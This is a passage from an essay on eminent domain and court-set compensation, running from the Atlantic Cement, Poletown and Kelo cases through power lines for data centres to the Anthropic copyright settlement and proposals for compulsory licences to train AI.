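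### The cement plant near Albany

New York's highest court ruled differently in 1970. The Atlantic Cement Company had invested more than $45 million in a plant near Albany and employed over 300 people there. Dirt, smoke and vibration from the plant damaged the land of seven neighbours who sued. The trial court put their total permanent loss at $185,000, about 0.4 per cent of the investment.

Under the existing New York rule, the neighbours in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* should have won an injunction. The majority opinion (Bergan 1970) describes an earlier case in which a pulp mill worth over $1 million polluted a farmer's stream. The court ordered the mill to stop even though the farmer's loss was slight. Judge Bergan read that case as holding that damage of $100 a year was enough for an injunction.

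The majority abandoned the rule. It ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbours permanent damages, which the trial court could recalculate. The payment would also bar later owners of the land from suing over the same pollution.

Bergan argued that closing the plant at once would be a drastic remedy for a comparatively small loss. He considered giving the company 18 months to eliminate the dust, but the trial court had found that the company already used the most modern equipment, and better methods would depend on industry-wide research. He also saw that a deadline would push the company to pay whatever the neighbours asked. He thought a court hearing a private dispute should not set air pollution policy, and noted that public health agencies could still act against the plant.

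Judge Matthew Jasen, dissenting, called this "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have given the company the 18 months. It had opened the plant in 1962 knowing that people lived nearby and that the dust would probably harm them. He also argued that the majority had in effect given a private business the power of eminent domain, which the state constitution reserved for public uses.

The two judges also disagreed about incentives. Jasen said that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to reduce the pollution. Bergan expected the risk of such awards to spur cement makers to do research. Both could be right, since other companies would still face the risk after Atlantic Cement had paid. But a firm has no financial reason to spend more than $185,000 to avoid a bill of that size, and the estimate covered only the seven people who had sued, although Jasen pointed out that the dust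 was harmful to the general public too.

The company's wealth mattered indirectly. Bergan was persuaded by the gap between the neighbours' loss and the cost of closing a $45 million plant. He didn't ask whether the company could afford the damages, and a heavily indebted owner of the same plant would presumably have got the same order. But under his reasoning, a company that can afford to build on a large scale before anyone sues has a better case for staying open than one with a cheap plant. An English court applying the *Shelfer* conditions would probably have refused to award damages in place of an injunction, because the neighbours' injuries were substantial.

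### A speedway in Suffolk

English judges have since moved closer to Bergan's position. The UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others v Lawrence and another* (2014) concerned noise from a stadium in the Suffolk countryside that had held planning permission for speedway racing since 1975. The justices restored an injunction limiting the noise but allowed the operators to ask for damages to replace it.

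According to the lawyer Andrew Francis, an injunction is still the starting point when someone infringes a property right, but the choice of remedy depends on all the facts. The defendant must show that damages would be suitable. Boodle Hatfield's *Rights of light injunctions sent to Coventry?* reports that the court criticised judges for following the *Shelfer* conditions slavishly. A judge may now award damages even when a case fails one or more of those conditions, and may take the public interest into account.

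Lord Sumption would have gone further, suggesting that "damages are ordinarily an adequate remedy for nuisance", as quoted in *Coventry v Lawrence* by the law firm CMS. Lord Mance was more cautious, observing that most people value an undisturbed home for reasons largely unrelated to money. CMS expected fewer injunctions after the decision.

None of the justices treated a defendant's ability to pay as a reason for letting a nuisance continue. But a judge who considers the public interest will hear about jobs and investment, and large companies can usually point to more of both. Lord Neuberger also thought it arguable that damages could reflect what the defendant gained by avoiding an injunction, as well as the fall in value of the claimant's property. An owner who was refused an injunction would then receive some of the surplus she might have bargained for.

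### Half as much again for the flooded

American legislatures had let private businesses take land long before the Albany case. A water mill needed a dam, which often flooded the fields upstream. Massachusetts passed the first mill act in 1714. The mill acts let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land without consent and pay for it.

*Takings*, Miceli and Segerson's (1998) survey of the economic literature, puts the compensation at 150 per cent of market value. Not every state required that much, but New Hampshire added 50 per cent to the damages that a jury or committee assessed. The Amoskeag Manufacturing Company, a large textile business, used the New Hampshire act to dam the Merrimack River and flooded the land of an owner named Head, who challenged the law. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885). The justices treated the act as a way of settling how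 owners of land along the same river could each use the water, since one owner could hardly build a dam without affecting the others.

Only some places on a river suit a dam, so an owner just upstream could easily hold out. Miceli and Segerson report that the legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts private takings when there is a holdout problem of this kind and the taker makes some effort to share the surplus. In his view, the 50 per cent premium meets the second condition. Miceli and Segerson add that it also helps to prevent excessive taking.

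For the earlier $400,000 house, the premium would raise the payment to $600,000, exactly the owner's minimum. It would hardly deter a billionaire who wanted the house for himself, but it could stop a business like Amoskeag from flooding land for a small profit.

### Detroit clears a site for General Motors

In 1980 General Motors planned to close its old Cadillac factory in Detroit and offered to build the replacement in the city if officials could find a large enough site. They chose about 465 acres, mostly in a neighbourhood called Poletown, where several thousand people lived. About 18 per cent of Detroit's workforce was unemployed, and the company expected the new plant to provide about 6,000 jobs. Residents who refused to leave went to court.

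In *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit* (1981), the Michigan Supreme Court let the city take the land. The majority held that creating jobs and reviving the local economy was a public purpose, and that the benefit to General Motors was incidental. It gave great weight to the judgment of the state legislature, which had authorised such projects. But it also said that when identifiable private parties stand to gain, "a court must inspect with heightened scrutiny" the claim that the public interest comes first. The judge in Vera Coking's case later quoted these words (opinion on FindLaw), but denied that New Jersey had adopted a stricter standard as a result.

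Detroit paid the owners, and courts settled the amount where they disagreed. According to Justice James Ryan, who dissented, the public would spend more than $200 million to acquire and prepare the land, and General Motors would buy it for about $8 million. The court-set price therefore placed almost no limit on General Motors, which was close to the position of a government that doesn't have to pay compensation. Miceli and Segerson explain that such a government will take too much land because the land looks free to it.

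Detroit had the power to take property, and General Motors' size gave it bargaining power over Detroit because other cities would have been glad to get its factory. This bargaining power mattered more than the company's ability to pay, since a poorer company could have afforded $8 million and a richer one could have paid the $200 million itself.

The same court overruled *Poletown* in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004). Wayne County wanted to build a 1,300-acre business and technology park beside Detroit's main airport, and predicted it would bring 30,000 jobs and $350 million in tax revenue. The county had bought most of the land from willing sellers, but nineteen parcels remained. Their owners seem to have been in much the same position as the last owner at Guidacres.

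The court ruled for those owners, adopting limits that Ryan had proposed in his dissent. The state could take land for a private company only if the project was impossible without compulsion, as with a railway or pipeline that needs an unbroken strip of land; if the company remained answerable to the public for how it used the property; or if something about the land itself, such as dangerous housing, gave the public a reason to take it. A business park met none of these conditions, and the court observed that developers all over the country had built such parks without eminent domain. According to Miceli and Segerson, one reason private developers can do this is that they can use "dummy" buyers, who acquire the parcels one by one without revealing the project. A public authority finds it harder to keep its plans secret.

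The Michigan court did not object to compensation at market value, and a higher offer would not have changed its decision. Under *Hathcock*, the size of a company's promises no longer justifies a taking, so a business gains less from being able to make large promises.

### New London and the nine owners

A year later the US Supreme Court decided *Kelo v. City of New London* by five votes to four. New London, Connecticut, had been losing people and jobs for decades. In 1998 the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research centre next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, and the city planned to redevelop 90 acres around it with a hotel, homes, offices and shops. Officials expected more than 1,000 jobs. Nine owners of 15 properties refused to sell, including Susette Kelo and a woman who had lived in her house since her birth in 1918.

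Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, upheld the takings. The city had adopted a comprehensive plan under a state law that specifically allowed eminent domain for economic development, and he saw no evidence that the city meant to favour a particular company. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined him but said courts should strike down a taking whose public benefits were a pretext for helping a private party. He noted that when the city made its plan, it did not know who most of the private beneficiaries would be.

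Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted in dissent that such takings would benefit those with disproportionate political influence, including large corporations and development firms. The majority replied in effect that voters and legislatures could deal with this, since each state was free to impose stricter limits. Many states did so. In Virginia, about three quarters of voters approved a constitutional amendment that narrowed the meaning of public use and required compensation to cover lost profits and lost access.

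The owners in New London were to receive market value, as Connecticut's courts determined it. The developer might not have paid even that, because one proposal was to lease it some of the land for 99 years at $1 a year in return for building what the plan required. Here too, a private business didn't need to be rich enough to cover the owners' compensation. Pfizer's investment made the neighbourhood attractive to the city's planners, but Pfizer was not taking the nine owners' land. The developer never built on the owners' sites as planned, and in 2009 Pfizer announced that it was leaving New London.

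### Vera Coking's judge

New Jersey's legislature had gone further than Connecticut's in helping one industry. *Trump Change*, an article about Atlantic City's casinos, describes the procedure. A developer chose the land, and the city planning board had to approve the project. The Casino Reinvestment Development Authority then tried to buy the land and went to court if an owner refused.

Donald Trump planned to turn a former Holiday Inn into a 361-room hotel. He wanted the lots owned by Coking and two neighbours for parking, a driveway and landscaping. The authority had resolved that Trump must reimburse it for whatever price the commissioners set, by payment, credit or other means.

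The judge accepted much of the authority's case. He found no sign that its officials had any motive other than promoting a hotel project, which the law allowed. Trump would gain a lot, but a casino operator was bound to gain from such a project. Extra parking, less traffic and more green space could all count as public benefits.

He objected that nobody had made Trump promise to provide the parking and open space for any definite time. The agreement required him to use the land for a hotel project only for a "reasonable period of time", and both sides admitted they had no particular period in mind. The authority offered to put a 30-year restriction in the deeds. But that restriction would have let Trump use the land for any kind of hotel project, and the authority had justified the taking by the parking and open space in this particular project.

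LexPlug's *CRDA v. Banin* states the rule that a public body can't condemn land for a private company without binding assurances that the company will use it for the stated public purpose. The decision didn't depend on Coking's attachment to her house or on the $251,250 offer. She might well have lost if the lawyers had drafted a tighter promise about parking. The rule does restrain rich takers in one respect, because it can force them to give up the freedom to use the land as they please, and they can't get that freedom back by paying more compensation.

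The same authority lost a similar case in 2019. It wanted the Atlantic City home of Charles and Lucinda Birnbaum to promote tourism, but had no specific plan for the site. According to the law firm McGivney & Kluger (2019), the appeal court called this a manifest abuse of power, because the authority could not reasonably assure it that any redevelopment would happen in the foreseeable future.

### Power lines for data centres

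The data centres that run AI systems need a great deal of electricity, and in the United States a private utility can often use eminent domain to deliver it. Georgia Power is planning a 35-mile transmission line southwest of Atlanta, and nearly 30 homes are in its path. *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the line needs more than 300 parcels of land and that data centres will use 70 to 80 per cent of its power. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company could not confirm that share and denies that it is building the line mainly for data centres.

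The company told Hong that it starts negotiations at 125 per cent of a property's appraised value. It condemns land in fewer than 1 per cent of its transactions, and had done so five times in the past year, never for a house. *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the company often pays well above market value. Ansley Brown, whose videos about her childhood home drew millions of views, called the sale forced. Georgia Power later reached an agreement with her mother, after a congressman took up the case.

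Owners may sell under the threat of condemnation, so a low number of condemnations does not show that most were free to refuse. The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* describes neighbours who sold their houses before the utility could take them. An owner who rejects the opening offer of 125 per cent of the appraisal risks getting a court-set price nearer 100 per cent, so she may accept an offer she would have turned down from an ordinary buyer. If her house is worth $400,000 on the market and $600,000 to her, accepting $500,000 leaves her $100,000 worse off.

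Owners who keep their homes may have to grant an easement, a permanent right to run lines across the land. David Needham, a lawyer for landowners, told Hong that easements also bind later owners and can forbid permanent buildings under the lines.

Georgia Power has a better case for taking property without the owners' consent than Trump or General Motors had. A power line needs a continuous route, so a single owner could block the whole project or force a costly detour. The line will also serve ordinary homes and businesses. State regulators approved the company's expansion plans, including nearly 10,000 megawatts of new generation, and expected data centres to use about 80 per cent of that power. The company says that it charges its largest customers more, and that this will save each household about $102 a year from 2029.

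The technology companies need not take part in any of the negotiations. Their wealth affects the landowners through their demand for electricity and the rates they can afford to pay for it. Thirty houses at $500,000 each would cost $15 million, while a company must invest at least $100 million in a Georgia data centre to qualify for the state's tax exemption. Doubling the price of every house would probably not stop the power line from being built.

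The Macon Melody's *Can Georgia Power use eminent domain for private purposes?* answers yes, citing *Kelo*, which sets only the federal limit. Georgia's legislature responded to *Kelo* in 2006 with a law that counts the operation of public utilities as a public use, but not economic development alone. Georgia Power can therefore take land because it is a utility. A data-centre company that wanted the same land for its own building would find it much harder to take.

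Other private companies with public functions have had mixed results. The Sandersville Railroad wants a strip 200 feet wide and 4.5 miles long in rural Georgia for a line serving a quarry and other users, AP News reported in *Judge rules Georgia railroad can seize land as landowners vow to fight* (2025). State regulators and a judge approved the taking. The Georgia Court of Appeals agreed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Appeals Court Sides with Railroad Company in Eminent Domain Fight* (2026). The Institute's lawyers represent the owners and said they would ask the court to reconsider.

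Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, wanted a 550-foot right of way across a farm to connect two wind farms to a $1.7 billion transmission line. Jaffe (2026), in *A judge told Xcel it couldn't condemn a farmer's land*, reports that the judge found the company had acted in bad faith and had no legal power to condemn the strip. By August 2026 Xcel had appealed to the state's supreme court, arguing that the future of clean energy in Colorado depended on the case. Xcel could easily have paid for the strip, but the farmer could refuse to sell unless the legislature had given the company the power to take it.

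## Does compensation still work when one taker takes a great deal?

Courts usually base compensation on what similar property sold for before the project began. When a project takes only a few properties, such as the three lots Donald Trump wanted in Atlantic City or the nearly 30 homes in the path of Georgia Power's line, people who lose a house can usually look for another nearby at about the old price. But when Detroit cleared a neighbourhood for General Motors, several thousand people needed somewhere to live at about the same time. If a taker removes a large share of a town's houses, replacements become scarce and the same payment buys less.

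### Six hundred homes at the price of one

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 similar homes, the owners' minimum selling prices rise evenly from $300,000 to $800,000, so each owner wants about $500 more than the one before. Only a few homes sell each year, and the sellers are the owners willing to accept the least, so the market value based on recent sales is about $300,000.

If someone takes the ten homes with the lowest minimums and pays $300,000 for each, the owners lose very little. The tenth owner would have wanted about $305,000, and the total shortfall is about $25,000. If he takes the 600 homes with the lowest minimums, the last owner would have wanted $600,000, and the total shortfall is $90 million. Taking 60 times as many homes makes the owners' total loss 3,600 times as large. For n takings the shortfall is roughly $250 × n², because each further taking reaches someone who values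 her home more.

| How the taker pays for 600 homes | Lowest payment | Highest payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-set price | $300,000 | $300,000 | $180 million |
| Each owner's own minimum | $300,000 | $600,000 | $270 million |
| One voluntary price for everyone | $600,000 | $600,000 | $360 million |

A buyer who needed consent and offered every owner the same price would have to pay each of them $600,000 to persuade the 600th, for a total of $360 million. He might get closer to $270 million by approaching owners separately and in secret, or pay more than $360 million if they found out and held out for more. The court-set price saves him $180 million compared with the single voluntary price. Half of that is what the owners would need, on top of the court-set price, to be no worse off, and the other half is what they would have gained by selling voluntarily.

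A real taker wouldn't know whose minimums were lowest. If he took 600 homes at random, the owners' minimums would average $550,000 and the shortfall would be $150 million.

Even paying all 600 owners their own minimums might not be enough, because those minimums depend on what else is for sale. An owner may accept $310,000 because she expects to find a similar house nearby for that much. After the takings at the court-set price, she and the other displaced owners each have $300,000, and no remaining owner would sell for less than $600,000. More money would help some of them stay, but only by displacing others, since only 400 houses remain for 1,000 households.

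How serious this is depends on how much of the market is taken. In a city of half a million homes, 600 takings would hardly affect prices. If builders could put up similar houses at the edge of the town for $320,000, the shortage might last only a year or two, although that wouldn't help someone who had to leave next month. Great wealth matters because it lets one person take a large share of a market. A trillionaire could take 600 homes in each of 100 towns for less than 2 per cent of his fortune.

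The low price also allows takings that do more harm than good, as it does with a single underpriced house. Miceli and Segerson cite the economist William Fischel's suggestion that market value may still be the best compromise, because paying owners more would raise taxes and reduce public works. That defence is much weaker when a trillionaire pays instead of taxpayers.

### Why courts ignore the rise in prices

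A court could revalue the homes as the takings went on. Suppose the taker takes 100 homes at a time, and before each batch the court resets the price to the lowest minimum among the remaining owners. The price then rises from $300,000 for the first batch to $550,000 for the sixth, and he pays a total of $255 million, close to the owners' combined minimums. But American and English law generally prevent a court from resetting the price this way if all six batches belong to one project.

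The American rule, the scope-of-the-project rule, comes from *United States v. Miller* (1943). The federal government planned a dam at Shasta, California, that would flood a railway line, and by March 1936 surveyors had staked out possible new routes across brush land. Over the next two years investors bought and subdivided plots there, and a settlement called Boomtown grew up. The government committed itself to the project in August 1937 and sued to take the land in December 1938. The owners wanted the full market value as of December 1938. The US Supreme Court excluded any increase since August 1937 that came from the project, because the new railway had been part of the project from that date and one probable route crossed their land. Three co-owners who had already drawn $850 each from the government's deposit had to repay some of it because the jury had awarded them less.

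The justices reasoned that compensation should make up for an owner's loss, and that people should not profit by speculating on what the government would have to pay. They also thought that someone whose land the government took late in a project had no better claim to the increase than someone whose land it took first. If the court in the town example kept raising the price, the sixth batch of owners would get $250,000 more than the first for similar houses, and everyone would have a reason to delay.

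The rule does not apply to land that the government originally left out of a project and later decided to take. The government must pay for any value the project has added to that land in the meantime, as the US Supreme Court repeated in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970). A taker who planned all 600 takings from the start would therefore pay less than one who took 100 homes and later decided to take more.

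Under the no-scheme principle in section 6A of the *Land Compensation Act 1961*, valuers in England must assume that the taker has cancelled the scheme behind the taking and has not acquired any land for it. To price the 600th home, a valuer would have to ignore the other 599 takings. The principle also protects owners, because valuers must disregard any fall in value that the scheme causes. If the taker boarded up the first 300 homes and made the rest hard to sell, he would still owe the later owners $300,000 each. He also could not normally claim afterwards that several separate takings had been one large scheme, unless the documents authorising them had identified it.

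Lord Nicholls gave the reasons for the principle in the House of Lords' decision in *Waters and others v. Welsh Development Agency* (2004). A public authority had taken 225 acres of farmland for a nature reserve, to make up for mudflats that a barrage across Cardiff Bay would flood. The owners valued the land at £4,500 an acre for farming and £13,000 as a nature reserve, but they wanted £28,000 because they considered the land indispensable to the barrage. Lord Nicholls wrote that when Parliament authorises a taking, it cannot intend to make the land more expensive. He also thought an authority should not have to pay prices that its own investment had inflated.

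But he recognised that a wider scheme could create greater inequality between people who lose their land at the old price and neighbours who keep theirs and benefit from the rise. He advised tribunals to be cautious about valuations that produced a gross disparity, and the disparity in the town would be very large.

Both rules make sense when public spending creates the increase. If the government builds a railway, the people whose land it needs have not earned the value the railway adds. But the displaced owners in the town want only enough money to buy the kind of house they had before, not a share of any improvement. Yet the American and English rules exclude price rises caused by scarcity as well as those caused by improvements.

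### What happened to people who received cash

Large dams and other development projects have displaced whole communities, and the governments behind them have usually paid in cash. In *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur 2002), Michael Cernea, the World Bank's first sociologist, argues that cash alone cannot restore people's livelihoods, and the economist Ravi Kanbur replies to such criticisms. Cernea cites an estimate that development projects displaced more than 20 million people in India between 1950 and 1980 and left three quarters of them worse off. Chinese estimates for more than 20 million people displaced by dams and other water projects were less bleak, with about a third resettled well, a third "so-and-so" and a third badly.

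One of Cernea's explanations is that land markets are often small, so when many displaced people look for land at once, prices rise and their compensation buys less. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, warns that land prices where people resettle can double or triple almost overnight.

Cernea also thinks that losing nearly everything at the same time as one's neighbours differs in kind from the losses economists usually have in mind. He lists nine risks, including unemployment, illness, hunger, the loss of shared land and the breakup of communities. He argues that even full compensation only replaces what people had, while nearby communities that were not displaced have kept growing richer. He therefore wants projects to invest in the people they displace as well as compensate them.

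Kanbur agrees that compensation often falls short. He adds that the gains and losses from many projects may not even out if the projects are very large or the losses do not fall at random. Both conditions would hold if a trillionaire kept taking cheap homes. But Kanbur also points out that cancelling a project can deny other poor people its benefits, and he favours a general safety net alongside compensation for each project.

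The Indian and Chinese totals do not show how much of the harm came from relying on cash. By Cernea's account, officials also undercounted people's assets, paid late and sometimes stole part of the money. A trillionaire could avoid those failures by paying promptly and in full. Official prices could be arbitrary too. In 2002 the Mexican government wanted 3,000 hectares near San Salvador Atenco for an airport. After farmers blocked a highway and took officials hostage, the government raised its offer about sevenfold. The farmers still refused, and the government cancelled the project.

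A household survey in West Bengal gives more precise evidence about prices. *Land Acquisition and Compensation in Singur* (Ghatak, Mitra and colleagues, 2012) studied land that the state government took for a car factory. The government's offers were close to market value on average. But official records listed most of the land that produced several crops a year as poorer, single-crop land, so the government offered too little for good land and too much for poor land. Owners with low offers were more likely to reject them. According to *Land acquisition and compensation*, the published version of the study, most of those affected were small landowners who farmed. A valuer can inspect a single farm, but someone pricing thousands of plots may have to rely on records like these, and can then make large errors on individual plots even if the average price is fair.

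Giving people land instead of money doesn't necessarily work better. *The long-term impacts of resettlement programmes resulting from dam construction projects* (Fujikura and Nakayama, 2013) compared six programmes that paid cash with four that provided land, nearly all of them at least 20 years after people had moved. It found no significant difference in effectiveness, and cash had a small advantage for farmers who wanted to change occupation. With only ten programmes, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

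The World Bank expects governments to pay owners more than the market price when projects it finances displace people. Under its standard for such projects, *ESS5* (2018), owners must receive replacement cost, which covers replacing what they lost plus moving expenses, fees and similar costs. If prices rise before payment, the government may have to update its rates. It must normally offer replacement land to people who live off the land. The Bank warns that relying too heavily on compensation has sometimes contributed to poverty. In the town, replacement cost would be at least $600,000 per owner for existing homes, twice the court-set price, and most owners would need newly built ones.

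These cases are evidence about the effects of taking from many people at once, not about the effects of the taker's wealth. Prices would rise for the same reason whether a state or a trillionaire displaced 600 households. The other harms might differ. Homeowners with salaried jobs can keep their income when they move, while farmers who lose their land may lose their work too. But a government that borrows from the World Bank must help displaced people restore their livelihoods, while a private taker might owe them nothing beyond the court-set price.

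### Control that nobody has paid for

Suppose the taker pays all 600 owners so generously that they are glad to have moved. He still owns most of the houses in the town. Each payment covers one owner's loss of one house, but together the houses give him power that none of the previous owners had.

A taker with 600 homes could use them to raise rents. Suppose he could let them all at $1,500 a month and collect $900,000. At $2,000 a month he would find only 500 tenants but collect $1 million, so he would leave 100 homes empty. A landlord with a single house would have no reason to do this, since an empty house earns nothing and one vacancy hardly affects rents. The 500 tenants would pay an extra $250,000 a month between them, and another 100 households would have to live somewhere else. Neither group would receive compensation, because the taker didn't take anything they owned.

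One person can gain control of an industry or a natural resource in the same way. If someone takes every quarry in a region and pays each owner in full, local builders are left with a single supplier. The last taking harms the builders much more than the first, because until then they could still buy stone from another owner. But a court that considers only what each quarry was worth to its owner may set the same price for both takings.

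American law keeps the value of this control out of the price. In *Miller*, the US Supreme Court said that the taker's gain cannot increase an owner's compensation, and that juries must ignore any special value the land has to the taker. It added that the Constitution does not require payment for harm to an owner's separate property nearby. If a woman lost her house and also owned a café on another lot, she would have no constitutional claim for the business the café lost when its customers moved away.

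Some of what people lose depends on how many of their neighbours leave. If one family moves out of a street, the others can find someone else to watch their children, but if 600 of the town's 1,000 households go, the people who stay may have nobody to ask. Losing neighbours can also make the remaining homes cheaper to take. Someone who wanted $700,000 because her friends lived nearby might accept $400,000 once they had gone. If the taker then paid her $400,000, he would cover what the house was worth to her by that point, but not the $300,000 of value that his earlier takings had destroyed.

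A court could try to charge the taker for the harm to tenants, shopkeepers and remaining residents. But it would have to predict how he would use his power over the coming decades, and many of the people he might harm would not yet live in the town.

He could also gain control of the town by buying the homes. An owner who accepts $600,000 may not think about how her sale affects her neighbours, so requiring consent doesn't prevent one landlord from dominating the town. Paying $360 million instead of $180 million wouldn't deter a trillionaire much either. But if 500 owners would not sell at any price, he could never own a majority of the homes.

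## Are AI companies already taking and paying?

Companies that train large AI models copy millions of books, articles and web pages, usually without asking the copyright owners. Some of these companies are among the best funded in the world, including Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. That payment covered something narrower than training, and no court set the price, so it only resembles taking under a liability rule.

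In the United States, the fair use doctrine lets people copy protected works for some purposes without permission or payment. If training is fair use, the developer holds the entitlement to copy, as the polluter holds the entitlement to pollute under Calabresi and Melamed's rule three. If it isn't, the copyright owner's protection depends on the remedy a court will give.

### What a copyright owner can ask for

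An injunction gives the owner something close to a property rule, because the developer must stop or get consent. US courts used to grant injunctions against infringers almost automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required patent owners to show, among other things, that money would not adequately compensate them and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Courts also apply this test to copyright. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can argue that switching off its model would hurt all of them, much as Atlantic Cement could point to its plant and its workers.

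An owner can instead claim actual damages, which cover her loss and any profit the infringer made from her work. If a company pirated a book it could have bought for $30, her provable loss may be little more than $30. To get more, she would have to show that the company should also have paid for a training licence, or work out how much of its profit came from one book among millions.

Statutory damages avoid that problem. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proof of loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Owners can claim these sums only if they registered the copyright in time. The higher awards resemble the "kicker" that Calabresi and Melamed would add to a thief's penalty. Because a court applies them to each work, the total can threaten even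 a very rich company.

### The Anthropic settlement

Andrea Bartz, a thriller novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. AP (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled the following summer that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. The company still faced a trial over the pirated copies, and the two sides agreed to settle in August 2025.

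A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), it covers 482,460 books, which works out at about $3,100 each before costs. The table shows what other awards would have cost in total and compares each with the $183 billion at which investors valued the company in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

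| Award per book | Total | Share of valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million | 0.05% |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million | 0.2% |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 0.8% |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | 8% |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 40% |

Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, which would not have covered even the ordinary maximum. The authors also had reasons to settle, since they might have lost at trial or on appeal, and the judge noted that courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a large class violate due process.

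The $1.5 billion was therefore a sum that both sides negotiated with the statutory range in mind. The judge decided only that the deal was fair, reasonable and adequate given the risks of continuing the lawsuit, and she didn't value anyone's book.

The settlement bound every owner in the class who didn't opt out in time, whether or not they had agreed to it. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 books, met the deadline. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to opt out in June 2026, more than four months late. The judge refused because the administrator had written to him three times. She made an exception for Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the English notice. By April, about 42,000 of the books were still unclaimed. Owners who neither claimed nor opted out gave up their right to sue and may get nothing.

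Still, owners who opted out kept the right to reject the price and sue for more. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers have done so. Vera Coking would have lost that right if the court had let the agency take her house.

### What the money bought

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up their claims over its past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over anything its models produce and over any conduct from 25 August 2025 onward. The company did not buy a licence to use the books in future. Some objectors wanted the court to impose a licensing scheme or order the company to delete models, but the judge said this went beyond the settlement.

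It isn't clear that the payment had much to do with training. AP describes it as compensation for training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on pirated books. But in the settlement Anthropic said it had not trained any of its commercially released models on files from the two pirate libraries.

Some of the money goes to publishers. If a trade book's publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the payment equally. Writer Beware estimates that one publisher, Bloomsbury, will receive about $21 million for 14,087 titles. One author complained that three of her books were left out of the settlement because her publisher had failed to register them, and that it would still take half the payment for the two it had registered.

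Those three books show how much the price depended on statutory damages. Their author can still sue, but without timely registration she can claim only actual damages, which may be less than a lawyer would charge to write a first letter.

### A fixed sum and a growing company

When Anthropic settled, its revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year, so the $1.5 billion settlement equalled more than three months' revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts revenue at $47 billion a year by late May 2026. At that rate, the settlement equalled less than 12 days' revenue. In November the company went public, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). As a share of the company's value, the settlement had fallen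 from 0.8 to 0.1 per cent in 14 months.

Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic was paying the settlement in four instalments, with the last due in September 2027. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) explains that the share sale brought that date forward, making the final $450 million due within 30 days. The administrator planned to start paying owners in the week of 23 November, with about 70 per cent of each award in the first round, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

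But Anthropic was not very rich when it downloaded the pirate libraries of books in 2021 and 2022. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, less than a tenth of what it later agreed to pay. Under eminent domain, a taker normally has to pay at about the time it takes the property, but a copyright infringer may pay years later, with money from a business that the copying helped build. Such a company needs investors who expect it to become rich more than it needs its own wealth.

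If owners had been able to refuse in 2021, they might have asked for shares or a percentage of future revenue, and some would now be much better off. Most would probably have got little, since no single book was essential to the company.

### What US courts have decided

The settlement left open whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Alsup's ruling on that point stands but does not bind other courts. In another case the same month as that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing Meta had too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. But he said that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

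In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the judges found no fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI. A company that trains a chatbot on novels can therefore argue that the decision doesn't apply to it. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reports that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

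Anthropic likewise told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The company still relies on fair use.

### Compulsory licences

Legislatures can replace this uncertainty with a compulsory licence, which is a liability rule. It lets anyone use a work in a specified way if they pay a rate set by statute or a public body.

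American songwriters have been subject to a liability rule since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed a recording of a song to be sold, anyone else may record their own version for a fixed royalty. Congress set the rate at two cents a copy and left it there until 1978, while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. Like the Roman fine of 25 asses, the royalty lost value because nobody updated it. A panel of specialised judges now revises the rate regularly.

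In December 2025 an Indian government department published a working paper proposing a much broader licence, a mandatory blanket licence for AI training, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to without negotiating with each owner. They would owe royalties only after launching a product commercially, Lokmat Times reports. Fox Mandal's *AI Training* (2025) adds that the royalties would depend on revenue and that owners could not opt out. The committee behind the paper rejected both free use, which technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

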